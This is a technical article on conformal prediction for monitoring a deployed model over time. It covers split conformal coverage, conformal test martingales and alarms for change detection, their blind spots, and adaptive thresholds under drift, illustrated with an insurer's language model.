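# Conformal prediction for monitoring model behaviour over time, and how its guarantees break when the method changes

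## Scores, exchangeability and the conformal coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that attaches a guaranteed error rate to a predictive model's outputs. It uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold, and the probability that a new case exceeds this threshold is at most a level the user chooses, such as 10%. The guarantee holds for both small and large samples and requires no knowledge of how the model works or how its errors are distributed. It does require the new case to resemble the past ones in a specific sense called exchangeability.

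This makes the technique attractive for monitoring a deployed AI system over months. But operators install newer models, rewrite the instructions or change the grading method, and they would like the record to continue across these changes. Whether the earlier scores are still relevant to the later ones depends on which step of the basic argument for the coverage guarantee the change breaks, so that argument comes first.

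In a 1998 conference paper, *Learning by Transduction* (reposted in 2013), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik attached a confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a standard classifier of the period. They interpreted this confidence through the odds of a fair lottery. Papadopoulos and co-workers added the simpler "split" version in 2002, according to the historical notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026). Most users now run the split version.

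### A monitored model, its scores and its method

Suppose an insurer has deployed a language model to answer customers' questions about their policies. For each question, the model assigns a probability to each answer on a short list. Human reviewers later establish the correct answer for a sample of the questions. The insurer wants to know whether the model's errors stay within the bounds that held at launch.

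The operator gives each case a *nonconformity score*, a number that is larger the more unusual an output is, or the worse it fits a candidate answer. One convenient score, the first example in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If the model assigned 0.93 to the correct answer, the score is 0.07, and if it assigned 0.04, the score is 0.96. If the model writes free text and there is no list of candidates, the operator can have a *judge*, a second language model, grade each reply and use the grade as the score. The past cases with known scores form the *calibration set*.

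The *method* consists of the model version, its settings (such as the randomness of its sampling), the prompt, the judge if there is one, and the scoring rule, which together determine the score a case receives. A *method change* means replacing any part of the method while the series continues. The customers and their questions are not part of the method and can change independently of it.

Scores are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. If the operator draws 101 questions at random, without replacement, from a log of 10,000, the draws are not independent, since each one removes a question from the pool, but they are still exchangeable, whatever the log contains. An operator who calibrates on January's questions and applies the threshold in February does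 not have random sampling to guarantee exchangeability, and is assuming that February's questions could just as well have come up in January.

### The threshold, step by step

Split conformal prediction turns the calibration scores into a threshold as follows.

1. Fix the method, using no calibration case to do so. The model must not have trained on those cases, because models tend to do better on their training data and the scores would run too low.
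2. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of the n calibration cases.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α and compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the k-th smallest. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
5. For a new question, compute the score that each candidate answer would receive if it were the correct one, and collect every candidate whose score is at most q. This collection is the *prediction set*.

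*Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, and a *miss* is a set that omits it.

With n = 100 and α = 0.10, (n+1)(1−α) is 90.9, which rounds up to k = 91. Suppose the 91st smallest score is 0.82. The prediction set then contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. Sets are larger on questions where the model is less certain. If the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two, but if it gives one answer 0.97, the set contains only that answer.

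For monitoring, the prediction sets may matter less than their misses. Once a reviewer establishes the correct answer to a new question, the set missed it exactly when that answer's score is above 0.82. The same test works for a judge's grades, where there are no candidate answers and the operator only checks whether a new grade is above the threshold.

If the calibration set is too small, k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite, and every prediction set includes every candidate. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the sets give the operator no information. Avoiding this requires at least 9 calibration cases at α = 0.10 and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

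### Why the rank of a new score gives coverage

If the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1−α. The proof requires only counting positions in a sorted list.

Sₙ₊₁ denotes the new case's score at its true answer, and we first assume that no two scores are equal. Every ordering of the n+1 scores is equally likely, so when they are sorted, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n+1 positions. The probability that it is in one of the first k is therefore k/(n+1).

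The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when it lands in one of the first k positions. If it has position r, then r−1 calibration scores lie below it. When r is at most k, fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score, lies above it. When r is greater than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, including the threshold. Coverage is therefore exactly k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1).

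In the worked case, coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%. Without the rounding and the "+1", an operator would use the 90th smallest of the 100 scores and get 90/101, or about 89.1%, which is below the target.

Tied scores can raise coverage but not lower it. If ties are broken at random, the new score's rank is still uniformly distributed, and any new score equal to the threshold is covered regardless of its rank. The excess coverage can be large for coarse scores, such as a judge's grades on a five-point scale. If 70% of replies get a 1, 25% get a 2 and the rest get higher grades, the 91st of 100 sorted grades will usually be a 2, and a threshold of 2 covers 95% of replies instead of 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess is at most the probability that the new score ties with some calibration score. A randomised version of the procedure removes the excess.

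The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model or the score. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The prediction sets are then random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the stated coverage. The guarantee still holds even though the sets are useless, so 90% coverage does not show that the model is good.

The proof requires exchangeable scores, but it is more natural to assume exchangeable cases. Exchangeable cases yield exchangeable scores when the same fixed function scores every case. A method change breaks this condition because one function produces the old scores and another produces the new one. A milder version of the problem arises when the operator uses the calibration data to choose the function. If the operator keeps whichever of two models did better on the calibration cases, then calibrates on those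 same cases, the guarantee lapses even though all the cases are exchangeable. Choosing on one batch and calibrating on another restores the guarantee.

### One realised threshold

The 90.1% is *marginal* coverage, an average over which cases ended up in the calibration set and which case comes next. The insurer's operator calibrates once, gets a threshold of 0.82 and uses it for months. A different 100 cases might have given 0.78 or 0.87, and each threshold has its own long-run miss rate.

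If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the distribution of those rates is known exactly. Let F(x) be the probability that a fresh score is at most x, so that the long-run coverage of the realised threshold q is F(q). Applying F to the calibration scores keeps their order and turns them into n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. F(q) is therefore the k-th smallest of these n draws, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution whatever F is. The miss rate, 1−F(q), follows Beta(n+1−k, k).

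For the insurer this distribution is Beta(10, 91), which has a standard deviation of about 0.030 and a mean of 10/101, or 0.099, in agreement with the marginal result. About 45% of calibration sets yield a threshold with a true miss rate above 10%, and about 5.5% yield one with a miss rate above 15%. If an operator sees 13% misses over a long stretch, the cause may therefore be an unlucky calibration set rather than a change in the model. With 1,000 calibration cases the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01, and a 13% miss rate would be much harder to attribute to chance.

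An operator can also guard against an unlucky calibration sample by choosing a stricter threshold. The true miss rate exceeds 10% exactly when too few calibration scores fall in the worst tenth of the distribution, and the number that fall there is binomial. With 100 calibration cases, using the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 91st keeps the true miss rate at or below 10% with probability 94%. This makes the prediction sets larger and lowers the average miss rate to about 6%.

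These statements need independence because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the calibration quantiles have to settle near the true quantiles as the calibration set grows, and exchangeability alone does not ensure this. Exchangeability is therefore enough for the marginal guarantee but not for any statement about the particular threshold now in use.

### Where the guarantee stops

Coverage can be 90% overall and still be poor for some kinds of case. Suppose 80% of the insurer's questions concern billing and 20% concern disputed claims. A miss rate of 4% on billing questions and 34% on disputed claims averages out to 10%. If the operator names the groups in advance, it can compute a separate threshold from each group's own calibration scores, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Each group needs at least roughly 1/α calibration cases.

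The remedy does not extend to every conceivable kind of case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a procedure achieves 90% coverage at every value of a continuous feature, for every possible distribution of the data, its prediction set must include any given answer, however absurd, with probability at least 90%. An exact value of a continuous feature almost never recurs, so the calibration data cannot rule out that the model behaves very differently at that value. The operator therefore has to choose some way of grouping cases.

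The guarantee also stops holding when the data change. If disputed claims rise from 20% of the questions to 60% after a storm, the threshold stays at 0.82, but a new score is no longer equally likely to take any position among the old ones. With the miss rates above, the overall miss rate would rise from 10% to 22%. Other changes could push it anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the theorem provides no way to detect that its assumption has failed.

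Finally, the 10% applies to a single new case. An alarm that goes off at the first score above the threshold will soon go off even when nothing has changed. The first new score stays below the threshold with probability 91/101. If it does, it joins the scores below the threshold, so the next one stays below with probability 92/102, and so on. The probability that all of the first ten stay below is about 0.37, so a false alarm occurs 63% of the time. Over fifty cases, it occurs more than 98% of the time. A stricter α only delays the false alarm, because an operator who keeps testing will eventually get a rejection. Checking after every case requires an *anytime-valid* alarm, whose error guarantee holds no matter when or how often the operator checks, and a fixed threshold does not provide that guarantee.

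## Conformal p-values and test martingales: raising an alarm when a stream changes

Conformal test martingales provide an anytime-valid alarm. The operator converts each new score into its rank among all the scores so far, bets imaginary money that these ranks will be unevenly spread, and tracks the winnings. If the scores are exchangeable, the bets are fair, and large winnings are unlikely however long the betting continues.

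### The online p-value

When the t-th score Sₜ arrives, the operator computes its *conformal p-value*:

pₜ = (number of scores among S₁, …, Sₜ above Sₜ + uₜ × number equal to Sₜ) / t

Here uₜ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, which breaks ties. The score always equals itself, so the second count is at least one. A small p-value means an unusually high score. If the insurer has 100 calibration scores and the next score is higher than all of them, its p-value falls between 0 and 1/101, or about 0.0099. If 50 of the old scores are higher, the p-value falls between 0.495 and 0.505. Some papers count the lower scores instead, which swaps the meaning of small and large p-values.

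Under exchangeability these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a result Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Vovk (2002). The proof is again by counting. A score's arrival rank is its rank among the scores seen so far. If there are no ties, each possible sequence of arrival ranks gives a different final ordering of the t scores. There are 1 × 2 × … × t sequences and equally many orderings, so each ordering comes from exactly one sequence. The orderings are all equally likely, so the sequences are too. Each rank is therefore uniform and independent of the earlier ones. The random number uₜ then spreads the rank evenly over an interval of width 1/t.

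The argument holds only if the operator adds each score to the reference set after ranking it. If the insurer ranked all new scores against the same 100 calibration scores, the p-values would be dependent. If that calibration set happened to have too few high scores, the later p-values would all tend to be too low, and someone betting on low p-values would grow rich even though nothing had changed.

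### Wealth and Ville's inequality

A bet is a non-negative function f on the interval from 0 to 1 whose average value there is 1, so that ∫f(p)dp = 1. The operator starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by f(pₜ) after each case:

Mₜ = f(p₁) × f(p₂) × … × f(pₜ)

Since pₜ is uniform whatever the earlier p-values were, the expected wealth after the next case equals the current wealth. A process with this property is a *martingale*, and Mₜ is a *conformal test martingale*.

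*Ville's inequality* guarantees that the probability of Mₜ ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. If the operator stops betting as soon as wealth reaches 1/δ, expected wealth is still at most 1, because stopping cannot make a fair game profitable. If wealth reaches 1/δ with probability P, those outcomes alone contribute at least P/δ to the expectation, so P is at most δ. An insurer that raises the alarm when wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising it falsely, even if it checks after every question for years.

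The bet f(p) = 0.5·p^(−0.5) increases wealth when scores are unusually high. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, and one of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. Wealth is unchanged at a p-value of 0.25, so under exchangeability it falls in three cases out of four, and the gains in the remaining quarter offset those losses on average. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply wealth by 125, enough to take it from 1 past the alarm level of 100.

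The operator may change the bet from case to case based on the earlier p-values, but not on the earlier raw scores. If the first score was 0.99, the second will probably be lower and its p-value above one half, so a bettor who knew the raw score could profit even if the stream had not changed. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an extreme example of what can go wrong when the operator also revises the scoring rule along the way. Suppose a rule assigns 1 to any output that has not occurred before and 0 to the rest. If outputs never repeat, each new one has the top rank on arrival, even though the stream is stable.

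### Bets for an unknown change

No single bet suits every change. The bet above loses money if scores fall, and a fall can matter too, for example when a faulty judge starts giving every reply the best grade. The operator also doesn't know in advance how far the scores will move.

The usual solution is to divide the initial wealth among several bets and add up the results, which still gives a martingale. One mixture in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas uses bets of the form r·p^(r−1), with r equal to 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Setting r to 0.50 gives the bet above, and setting it to 1 means not betting. With equal shares, the total wealth is always at least a fifth of what the best of the five bets would have reached alone.

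*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixture that covers both directions, called the *Simple Jumper*. It starts with a third of the wealth on each of three bets: 1.5 − p, which pays for small p-values, 0.5 + p, which pays for large ones, and a constant 1. Before each case, 1% of the wealth in each bet is pooled and divided equally among the three, so a bet that has lost for a long time never runs out of money. The Simple Jumper can gain at most 50% per case, so it responds slowly to a drastic change, but it also loses little while nothing happens. In simulations of a million uniform p-values, its median loss works out at about 0.4% per case.

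### Alarms with a limited frequency

Ville's inequality limits the probability that a false alarm *ever* occurs. Operators who would accept an occasional false alarm to get a quicker response can use two older procedures from industrial quality control, both of which compare present wealth with past wealth.

The conformal *CUSUM* procedure uses the largest ratio Mₜ/Mᵢ over all earlier times i, including the start. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure uses the sum of these ratios. When wealth is a product of bets, both are easy to update:

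Cₜ = f(pₜ) × max(Cₜ₋₁, 1)  and  Rₜ = f(pₜ) × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM corresponds to a gambler whose wealth is topped up to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and Shiryaev–Roberts to a gambler who receives one new unit before every case. Each method raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a chosen level c.

If nothing has changed, a false alarm takes at least c cases on average. Each bet is fair and each case brings one new unit, so R grows by an average of 1 per case. The CUSUM statistic never exceeds R, so it cannot reach c sooner. An insurer that reviews 50 cases a week could set c to 2,600 and expect to wait at least a year for a false alarm.

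Even if the average time to a false alarm is a year, an alarm can come much sooner. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with c set to one million and no change in the data. The mean time to an alarm was 1.125 million cases, slightly above c because the statistic usually overshoots. The median was only 0.78 million, and a quarter of the alarms came before 0.32 million.

### Detection delays on the Wine Quality data

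Vovk and colleagues tested these procedures on a public dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. A model trained on white wines predicts wine quality. The stream then switches to red wines, for which the model's predictions are worse. In their systematic comparison, they drew 1,000 white wines for training, another 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 red wines to follow, and repeated this 1,000 times, always using the Simple Jumper. They measured delay as the number of red wines up to the alarm.

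| Score | Wealth reaches 100 | CUSUM reaches 10,000 | Shiryaev–Roberts reaches 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Signed error, support vector regression | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

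*Median delays in Vovk and colleagues.*

The choice of score affects the delay far more than the choice of alarm rule. Using absolute instead of signed errors tripled the delay for the random forest, probably because absolute errors partly hide a consistent over- or underestimate. With absolute errors from support vector regression, at least a quarter of the runs produced no alarm from the wealth or CUSUM rules within the 1,000 red wines.

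The quickest score was the distance from a wine to its nearest neighbour in the training data, which uses no quality ratings. A score like this would spare the insurer the wait for human reviewers, but it responds to unfamiliar inputs whether or not the model predicts well on them. An error-based score raises no alarm if the model predicts well on the new inputs. Vovk and colleagues consider this correct, since the model then needs no retraining.

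The three alarm rules gave nearly equal results because of the set-up. The change came after only 1,000 calibration cases, over which the Simple Jumper's wealth typically falls by a factor of about 50. That loss roughly offsets the gap between a wealth threshold of 100 and a CUSUM threshold of 10,000. The rules also have different guarantees, so the columns do not compare them at equal risk. The switch from white to red wine is an easy case because it is sudden and complete.

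For practical use, Vovk and colleagues propose splitting the training data into three parts and running three martingales, each with one part as its calibration set and a model trained on the other two. The operator retrains when two of the three martingales reach 100. The expected number that falsely reach 100 is at most 0.03, so the probability that two or more do is at most 1.5%. Vovk and colleagues also advise randomly shuffling new cases within each batch before adding them, so that irrelevant patterns do not trigger the alarm. If the insurer's billing questions cluster at the end of the month, shuffling each month's cases removes that pattern.

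An alarm indicates that exchangeability has failed but doesn't identify the cause. A new judge can shift the ranks just as red wine does. Whether wealth from before the judge was replaced still counts as evidence is a separate problem.

### Why a long quiet period slows detection

While nothing changes, typical wealth shrinks, and expected wealth stays at 1 only because wealth becomes enormous in rare streams. With the bet 0.5·p^(−0.5), the natural logarithm of wealth falls by 0.19 per case on average, so wealth is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴ after 1,000 cases without a change. Even if every later p-value were 0.01, the operator would need about 123 of them to raise wealth to 100, compared with three if the change came at the start.

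A better bet does not solve this. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyse a case in which the bet matches the change exactly, and show that the delay still grows in proportion to the quiet period and is at least about 9% of its length when the period is long. A mixture of bets has a related weakness. The most cautious bets lose least in a quiet period, so they end up with nearly all the remaining wealth, but they may be the wrong ones for the change that comes. Taking ratios, as in CUSUM, does not undo this shift of wealth within the mixture.

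Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore start a new martingale at every case and give the one that starts at case k a share wₖ of the initial wealth. These *restart weights* add up to at most 1, so the total still satisfies Ville's inequality. (They are unrelated to the weights in weighted martingales, which correct the p-values for a shift in the cases.) Whenever the change comes, one martingale has just started and has no losses to recover, so it only has to make up for its small share. With the weights that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend, the share at case 1,001 is about 1 in 48,000, and ten p-values of 0.01 are then enough to reach 100. If all the weights equal 1, the total no longer satisfies Ville's inequality, but it does give a guarantee on the average time to a false alarm, as Shiryaev–Roberts does.

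In the simulations, scores came from a normal distribution whose mean rose from 0 to 1.2 standard deviations after T cases. Each stream then ran for another 5T cases. There were 50 streams for each T, with a 5% limit on false alarms. The martingale without restarts raised no alarm in any tabulated setting. With restarts, it detected 86% of changes for T = 1,000, with a median delay of 37 cases, and 100% for T = 2,000, with a median delay of 34.5 cases.

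The contrast is partly due to the choice of bet. Both versions used 0.15·p^(−0.85), which typically cuts wealth by almost two thirds with each case when nothing has changed. A martingale that loses 0.4% per case, like the Simple Jumper, would have had far less lost wealth to regain. The simulations also leave out the most ambitious part of the paper, a method that learns the best score from earlier ranks and, in theory, detects late changes with the shortest possible delay.

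For T = 250, the restarted version detected only 28% of the changes, even though each stream continued for 1,250 cases after the change. Restarting cannot help here because the problem is in the p-values.

### Why the signal fades after the change

Every new score joins the reference, so scores that follow a change are soon compared with one another as well as with the old scores. Suppose the insurer has 100 old scores and every score after the change exceeds all of them. The m-th new score then falls among the top m of 100 + m scores, and its p-value is uniform between 0 and m/(100 + m). That upper limit is about 0.01 for the first new score, 0.09 for the tenth, 0.5 for the hundredth and 0.9 for the nine-hundredth. With the bet 0.5·p^(−0.5), wealth tends to grow for about 210 cases after the change and then to shrink.

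A change this drastic still triggers the alarm in good time, since wealth grows by a factor of about 10²⁴ before it starts to fall, but a milder change may not. If the new scores spread over the upper half of the old range, wealth under the same bet typically grows for only about 56 cases and peaks near 30 times its value at the change. It could then never reach an alarm level of 100, even if it was at 1 when the change came.

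The wine data show the same pattern. With absolute errors from the random forest, one of the three martingales stopped growing around observation 2,000, about 900 red wines after the change, by which time red wine was no longer unusual.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no alarm can fully avoid this limit if it controls the probability of ever sounding falsely and assumes nothing about the two distributions. If a stream changes after case 250, only its first 250 cases distinguish it from a stream that came from the new distribution all along, and more monitoring adds no information about those cases. The number of scores from before the change therefore limits the available evidence, which explains why detection improved as T grew.

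The insurer should therefore collect a large reference set before it relies on the alarm. It should also record the highest wealth so far, because Ville's inequality applies to the peak, and wealth may later fall only because the new behaviour has become the norm.

### A fixed reference set

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prevent the fading by ranking every new score against a fixed reference set that new scores never join. The p-values are then no longer independent, as noted above, and an unlucky reference set could produce steady false winnings. Liu and colleagues adopt a remedy from an earlier detector by Shaer and co-workers, which charges each bet a fee for this uncertainty. In its simplest form, a bet multiplies wealth by

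1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε)

where η, between −1 and 1, sets the direction and size of the bet, ε is a margin for the error in the reference set, and κ is a constant that keeps the factor from going negative. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the margin, ε is about 0.043. A bet makes money on average only if the mean rank differs from one half by more than that, so this alarm has no assured power against smaller changes, however long they last. The overall false-alarm probability is also a little higher. At 5% for the alarm and 5% for the margin, it can reach 9.75%. And the guarantee needs independent draws from one distribution, where the online p-values need only exchangeability.

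A fee on every bet would drain wealth in a quiet period, and the remedy is again to restart. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among all possible start times, and the share for a start at case s shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s. Each share stays in cash until its start time, then follows a strategy that averages over all fixed splits between cash, a bet on high ranks and a bet on low ranks, giving more weight to splits that have earned more since that start. The operator only has to tune the two error levels.

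They measured the delays on synthetic scores and on images. In a synthetic test with 1,000 reference scores, the mean score rose by one standard deviation. The earlier detector's median delay grew from 24 cases for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 quiet cases. For changes after 4,000 cases, the restarted detector caught 90% within 72 cases, while the earlier one needed 245. In the image test, the score was an image classifier's uncertainty, and corrupted pictures followed 8,000 clean ones. The median delay was 51 images for the restarted detector and 245 for the earlier one. Restarting helped little when the change came early. The synthetic delays were similar for immediate changes, and the older methods were faster for changes after 125 clean images.

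If the operator limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the detection delay must depend to some extent on the length of the quiet period. Suppose the limit is 5% and the alarm must catch any change within 50 cases. Between cases 10,000 and 20,000 there are 200 separate windows of 50, and their false-alarm probabilities can add up to at most 5%. At least one window therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 4,000, and an alarm there requires strong evidence to match. The required strength of evidence rises in proportion to elapsed time, and the number of cases needed to provide it rises with the logarithm of elapsed time. Liu and colleagues prove that no detector can do better in general, even one that knows the distributions before and after the change in advance. The delays they report follow this pattern, rising by 2 to 4 cases on the synthetic data each time the quiet period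 becomes 2.7 times longer.

### Changes that leave the p-values uniform

All these alarms can detect a change only if it affects the ranks of the scores. Exchangeable scores give uniform p-values, but p-values can also be uniform when the cases are not exchangeable. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs a large change that no conformal test martingale using the chosen score can detect.

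In the construction, the task is to predict Y from X. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The score is the true probability density of Y given X, which is the ideal choice for prediction. The best prediction of Y is X/2, and the density depends only on the prediction error Y − X/2. If the means move from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the average error is still 10 − 20/2 = 0 and the errors have the same spread, so the distribution of the scores is exactly the same as before. The same holds for any shift that changes the mean of Y by half the change in the mean of X.

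Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 pairs before the change and 10,000 after it. The two groups form separate clouds on a plot, yet the p-values stayed uniform and the Simple Jumper's wealth kept falling. A much smaller shift, to (2, 2), lies off the line and moves the average error to 1, and wealth in that run ended above 10²⁵⁵.

The undetected shift changes neither the coverage nor the width of the prediction intervals, because the coverage guarantee and the alarm depend on the same ranks. Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that the martingale tests only for changes that disturb the p-values and hence the guarantee. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator who cares only about overall coverage.

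This is less reassuring to someone who cares about particular kinds of case. If the insurer's model gets worse on disputed claims and better on billing questions, the distribution of the combined scores can stay the same, and the alarm then doesn't go off. A separate martingale for each kind of case would reveal the change.

The operator can monitor several scores at once. In the Gaussian example, a score based on the distance of (X, Y) from its old mean detects the shift immediately. Adding alarms requires stricter thresholds to keep the total risk of a false alarm the same. With two alarms and an overall limit of 1%, each should go off only when its wealth reaches 200. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open which scores permit undetectable changes of this kind, and suggests that exact cases may be rare or impossible for the flexible models used in practice. But someone who knows the score and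 the old distribution might be able to construct such a change deliberately.

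## Adaptive thresholds that hold average coverage while the data drift

A test martingale can alert the insurer to a change in its scores, but the threshold stays at 0.82 and the prediction sets keep missing too often. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold, raising it after each miss and lowering it slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run miss rate near its target however the data or the scoring method changes, but it guarantees very little about the cases just after a change.

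### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, compute each threshold as in split conformal prediction, but replace the fixed rate α with a working level αₜ that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set for case t missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, γ is a step size, and α is still the target. A lower working level gives a higher threshold and a larger set. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

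With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005 (the value in their experiments), each miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and each covered case raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine covered cases, and the level is stable only if about 10% of the sets miss.

### Why the long-run average holds

The working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is below 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. The level can therefore fall only when it is at 0 or above, and any single drop is smaller than γ, so it never goes below −γ. The upper bound follows in the same way.

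Now add up the updates for cases 1 to T. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses)

and, after division by γT,

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the gap between the average miss rate and α is at most (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(γT). For α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000.

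The gap of 0.18 is larger than the target of 0.10, but it applies only to sets that miss too rarely. The limit is tighter for sets that miss too often. The level can fall from 0.1 to −0.005 at most, so the number of misses never exceeds 10% of the cases by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21. This means at most 121 misses after 1,000 cases and 1,021 after 10,000.

The argument doesn't use probabilities or assume exchangeability. It requires only that a set containing every answer is always right and an empty set is always wrong. The scoring function can be different at every step, which Gibbs and Candès allow because they expect users to refit their models. The limit of 21 excess misses therefore still applies after a method change, even if the insurer replaces the model, the prompt and the judge on the same day.

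### Tracing a sudden change

Suppose the insurer applies the rule to a judge's grades, where a miss is a grade above the threshold. The insurer has 100 old grades between 0 and 1, and the working level is 0.1 when a new judge takes over. The new judge grades from 10 to 100, so every new grade is higher than every old one.

| Case after the change | Working level | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
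| 1 | 0.1000 | 91st smallest old grade | miss |
| 2 to 20 | 0.0955 falling to 0.0145 | higher old grades | 19 misses |
| 21 | 0.0100 | largest old grade | miss |
| 22 to 30 | 0.0055 rising to 0.0095 | infinite | 9 covered |
| 31 | 0.0100 | largest old grade | miss |

*The update rule with α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 100 fixed calibration scores.*

After 21 misses in a row, the level is so low that 100 calibration scores no longer give a finite threshold. The next nine cases pass automatically, then the threshold returns to the largest old grade and the tenth case misses. This cycle repeats forever with a miss rate of exactly 10%, but the threshold no longer distinguishes good replies from bad ones.

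This barely changes the running average. If 100 of the 1,000 cases before the change were misses and 28 of the next 100 were too, the average rises only from 10% to 11.6%. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, note that the same sum gives the exact miss rate over any stretch of K cases from the record of the working level, as α plus the fall in that level divided by γK. Here the level fell by 0.09 over 100 cases, so the miss rate was 0.10 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.28.

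The cycle occurs because the calibration scores are fixed. If the insurer always used the latest 100 grades, new grades would gradually replace the old ones. After seven misses the threshold would already be one of the new grades, and the rule could settle at a useful value.

A milder change leads to a slower correction. If a new model version misses three times as often as the working level implies, the miss rate jumps to 30% and the correct level becomes 0.033. The gap between the working level and the correct one then shrinks by an average of 1.5% per case, so the miss rate is about 20% after 46 cases and 12% after 150. The full correction takes about 13 extra misses. A step size ten times larger would reduce this to one or two, but a single miss would then lower the level by 0.045, which would take it from 0.033 to below 0 and make the next prediction sets unlimited. In the analysis by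 Gibbs and Candès, the best step size grows with the square root of the typical change in the correct level from one case to the next, but the operator does not know how large that change is.

Correct average coverage can be achieved without looking at any data. Nine prediction sets that contain every possible outcome, followed by one empty set, cover exactly 90% of cases. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) give a formal version of this example in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* to show why the long-run average is a poor measure of quality.

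On real data, the rule has done much better than these worst cases. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks, using the latest 1,250 trading days as the calibration set. Coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. With a fixed level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. The results also depended on the score, which divided each error by the predicted volatility and so stayed fairly stable over time. Without this division, the rule's coverage varied much more.

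The rule also requires checking after each case whether the set missed the correct answer. The insurer's reviewers establish correct answers only for a sample of cases, so the bound applies only to those. Their answers also arrive some days late, and Wang and Girolimetto (2026) report in *conformalForecast*, a paper on forecasting software, that the long-run guarantee does not automatically carry over when the rule runs on delayed results from forecasts several steps ahead.

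### What the later variants add

**Several step sizes.** Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, removed the need to choose one step size. Their method, DtACI, runs eight copies of the rule with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and uses a weighted average of their levels. After each case, the operator finds the level at which the set would just have contained the true answer. Each copy's penalty is the difference between its level and this one, multiplied by 0.9 if the copy's level was too high and by 0.1 if it was too low. Copies with large penalties lose weight, but the method always redistributes a small share of the total weight among all eight, much as the Simple Jumper redistributes its wealth.

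DtACI also gives a guarantee for shorter periods. Over any stretch of a chosen length (500 cases in Gibbs and Candès's experiments), the expected average penalty is close to that of the best changing sequence of levels, provided that sequence changes little. However, the long-run average is no longer guaranteed to be exact unless the weights react more and more slowly to new cases. Gibbs and Candès advise against slowing the weights and found the bias from not doing so negligible in their examples. In a simulation where jumps in the data went from small to large and back, DtACI adjusted its step size quickly. An earlier method that weighted all past cases about equally was slow to increase its step size and never reduced it again.

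**Decaying steps.** Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, update the threshold q directly by qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + ηₜ(errₜ − α). They prove that if the step size ηₜ is constant, the threshold's true coverage returns to 0% and to 100% infinitely often, even for independent draws from one distribution. If ηₜ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as t^(−0.6), coverage converges to the 90% target on such data. The bound on the gap between long-run average coverage and the target still holds for arbitrary data, but it is weaker. For scores between 0 and 1, it is about 0.05 after 10,000 cases, compared with 0.002 for a constant step of 0.05.

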